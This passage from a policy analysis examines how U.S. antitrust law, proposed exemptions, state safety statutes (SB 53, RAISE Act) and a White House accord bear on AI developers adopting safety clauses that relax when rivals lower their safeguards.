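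The bill only partly covers a shared trigger. It covers a promise to keep a testing period, but not an agreement to shorten one, because that neither delays nor limits anything. The Justice Department could also seek to stop joint conduct that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Drafters would therefore do better to write a pact that ends when enough members stop complying, and leaves each company to decide alone what to do, than one that moves every member to an agreed lower standard.

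The protection for sharing information does not cover boycotts, so keepers that jointly cut a defector off from safety research might not be covered. It also excludes exchanges of cost information, which could include the spending figures behind a compute-share trigger. An auditor that published only percentages might avoid this second problem.

The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026) and does not appear to have advanced since. Its supporters have also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow one in that bill earlier in the year. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the 2015 cybersecurity law on which the Senate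 bill is modelled is in force only through a temporary extension, which expires on 11 December.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but political support for it looks weak. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The designs give some basis for this suspicion, since a 40% trigger would let the largest companies decide when everyone's restraint ends.

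In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts considered what the law should do if AI companies agreed to slow or coordinate new releases. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. Writing in Just Security, people who advised the bill's sponsors object that such letters often take months and that agency guidance does not stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law. The delay matters a great deal for a warning about an attack in progress, but much less for a trigger that developers expect to keep for years. Developers could therefore reasonably ask for a letter before adopting such a trigger.

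### Parallel policies without an agreement

Each developer could instead write and publish its own clause, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their present provisions. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in purely voluntary pausing, because a Section 1 case requires an agreement and a company acting alone has not made one. If OpenAI raised its threshold to two, Google could read the new wording and decide to do the same.

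American courts do not treat parallel conduct by itself as an agreement, but they may infer one from additional evidence, such as private talks just before every company acts. Six policies published in the same week with the same threshold, annex and auditor would make that inference more likely.

Public statements can also cause legal trouble if they amount to an offer to a rival. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had told analysts what the company would charge if its only major rival went along. "We will keep our testing period if you keep yours" has a similar form, although safeguards are not prices and a company has an obvious reason to tell the public how it protects its models. A clause that only states when C will relax its safeguards, with no request to anyone else, is safer.

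C could avoid raising its threshold alone by announcing that the higher threshold will take effect once three rivals have published one at least as high, much as a treaty takes effect after enough ratifications. But that announcement would look more like an offer to competitors. C could avoid this by raising its threshold unconditionally and hoping that others follow. The risk is modest, because if nobody copies the higher threshold, C will be released in the same 41% of years as before.

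The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with access for outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised unilaterally, and then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries. Amodei concedes that some of this coordination is legally challenging and will need government support.

### How far current law lets a developer relax

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check what they report, an approach that Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify". Whether the law enforces a competitor-conditional clause depends on which document contains it. If the framework C publishes under the law says that two rivals must lapse before C relaxes its safeguards, relaxing after one lapse would breach that framework unless C amended it first. If the clause appears only in a separate voluntary policy, as OpenAI's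 does, the law does not enforce the required number of rivals.

New York's RAISE Act will work similarly from 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue, so it would not by itself deter a developer that expected to gain months on its rivals. The reporting duty may matter more, because an incident report could reveal that a company had quietly dropped a safeguard.

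The White House accord of September 2026 imposes no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reported that President Trump described it as morally binding. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. These checks concern whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could arguably lower a safeguard openly, operate the weaker version properly and still satisfy its auditor. The checks would at least make it harder to relax a safeguard without the company's directors knowing. The companies also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, which gives them a place to discuss triggers, but a voluntary accord cannot exempt those discussions from the Sherman Act.

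The federal government can also keep a developer from using the freedom its clause provides. In 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days. The government has not published its newer framework for frontier models, so even which models it covers is unclear (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). A developer whose rivals had relaxed their safeguards might therefore cut its own testing to 30 days and still have to wait for officials before releasing the model.

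Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring the safeguards, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. An American developer that violated the requirement would then face a legal penalty, and the others would need a trigger mainly for rivals outside American jurisdiction.
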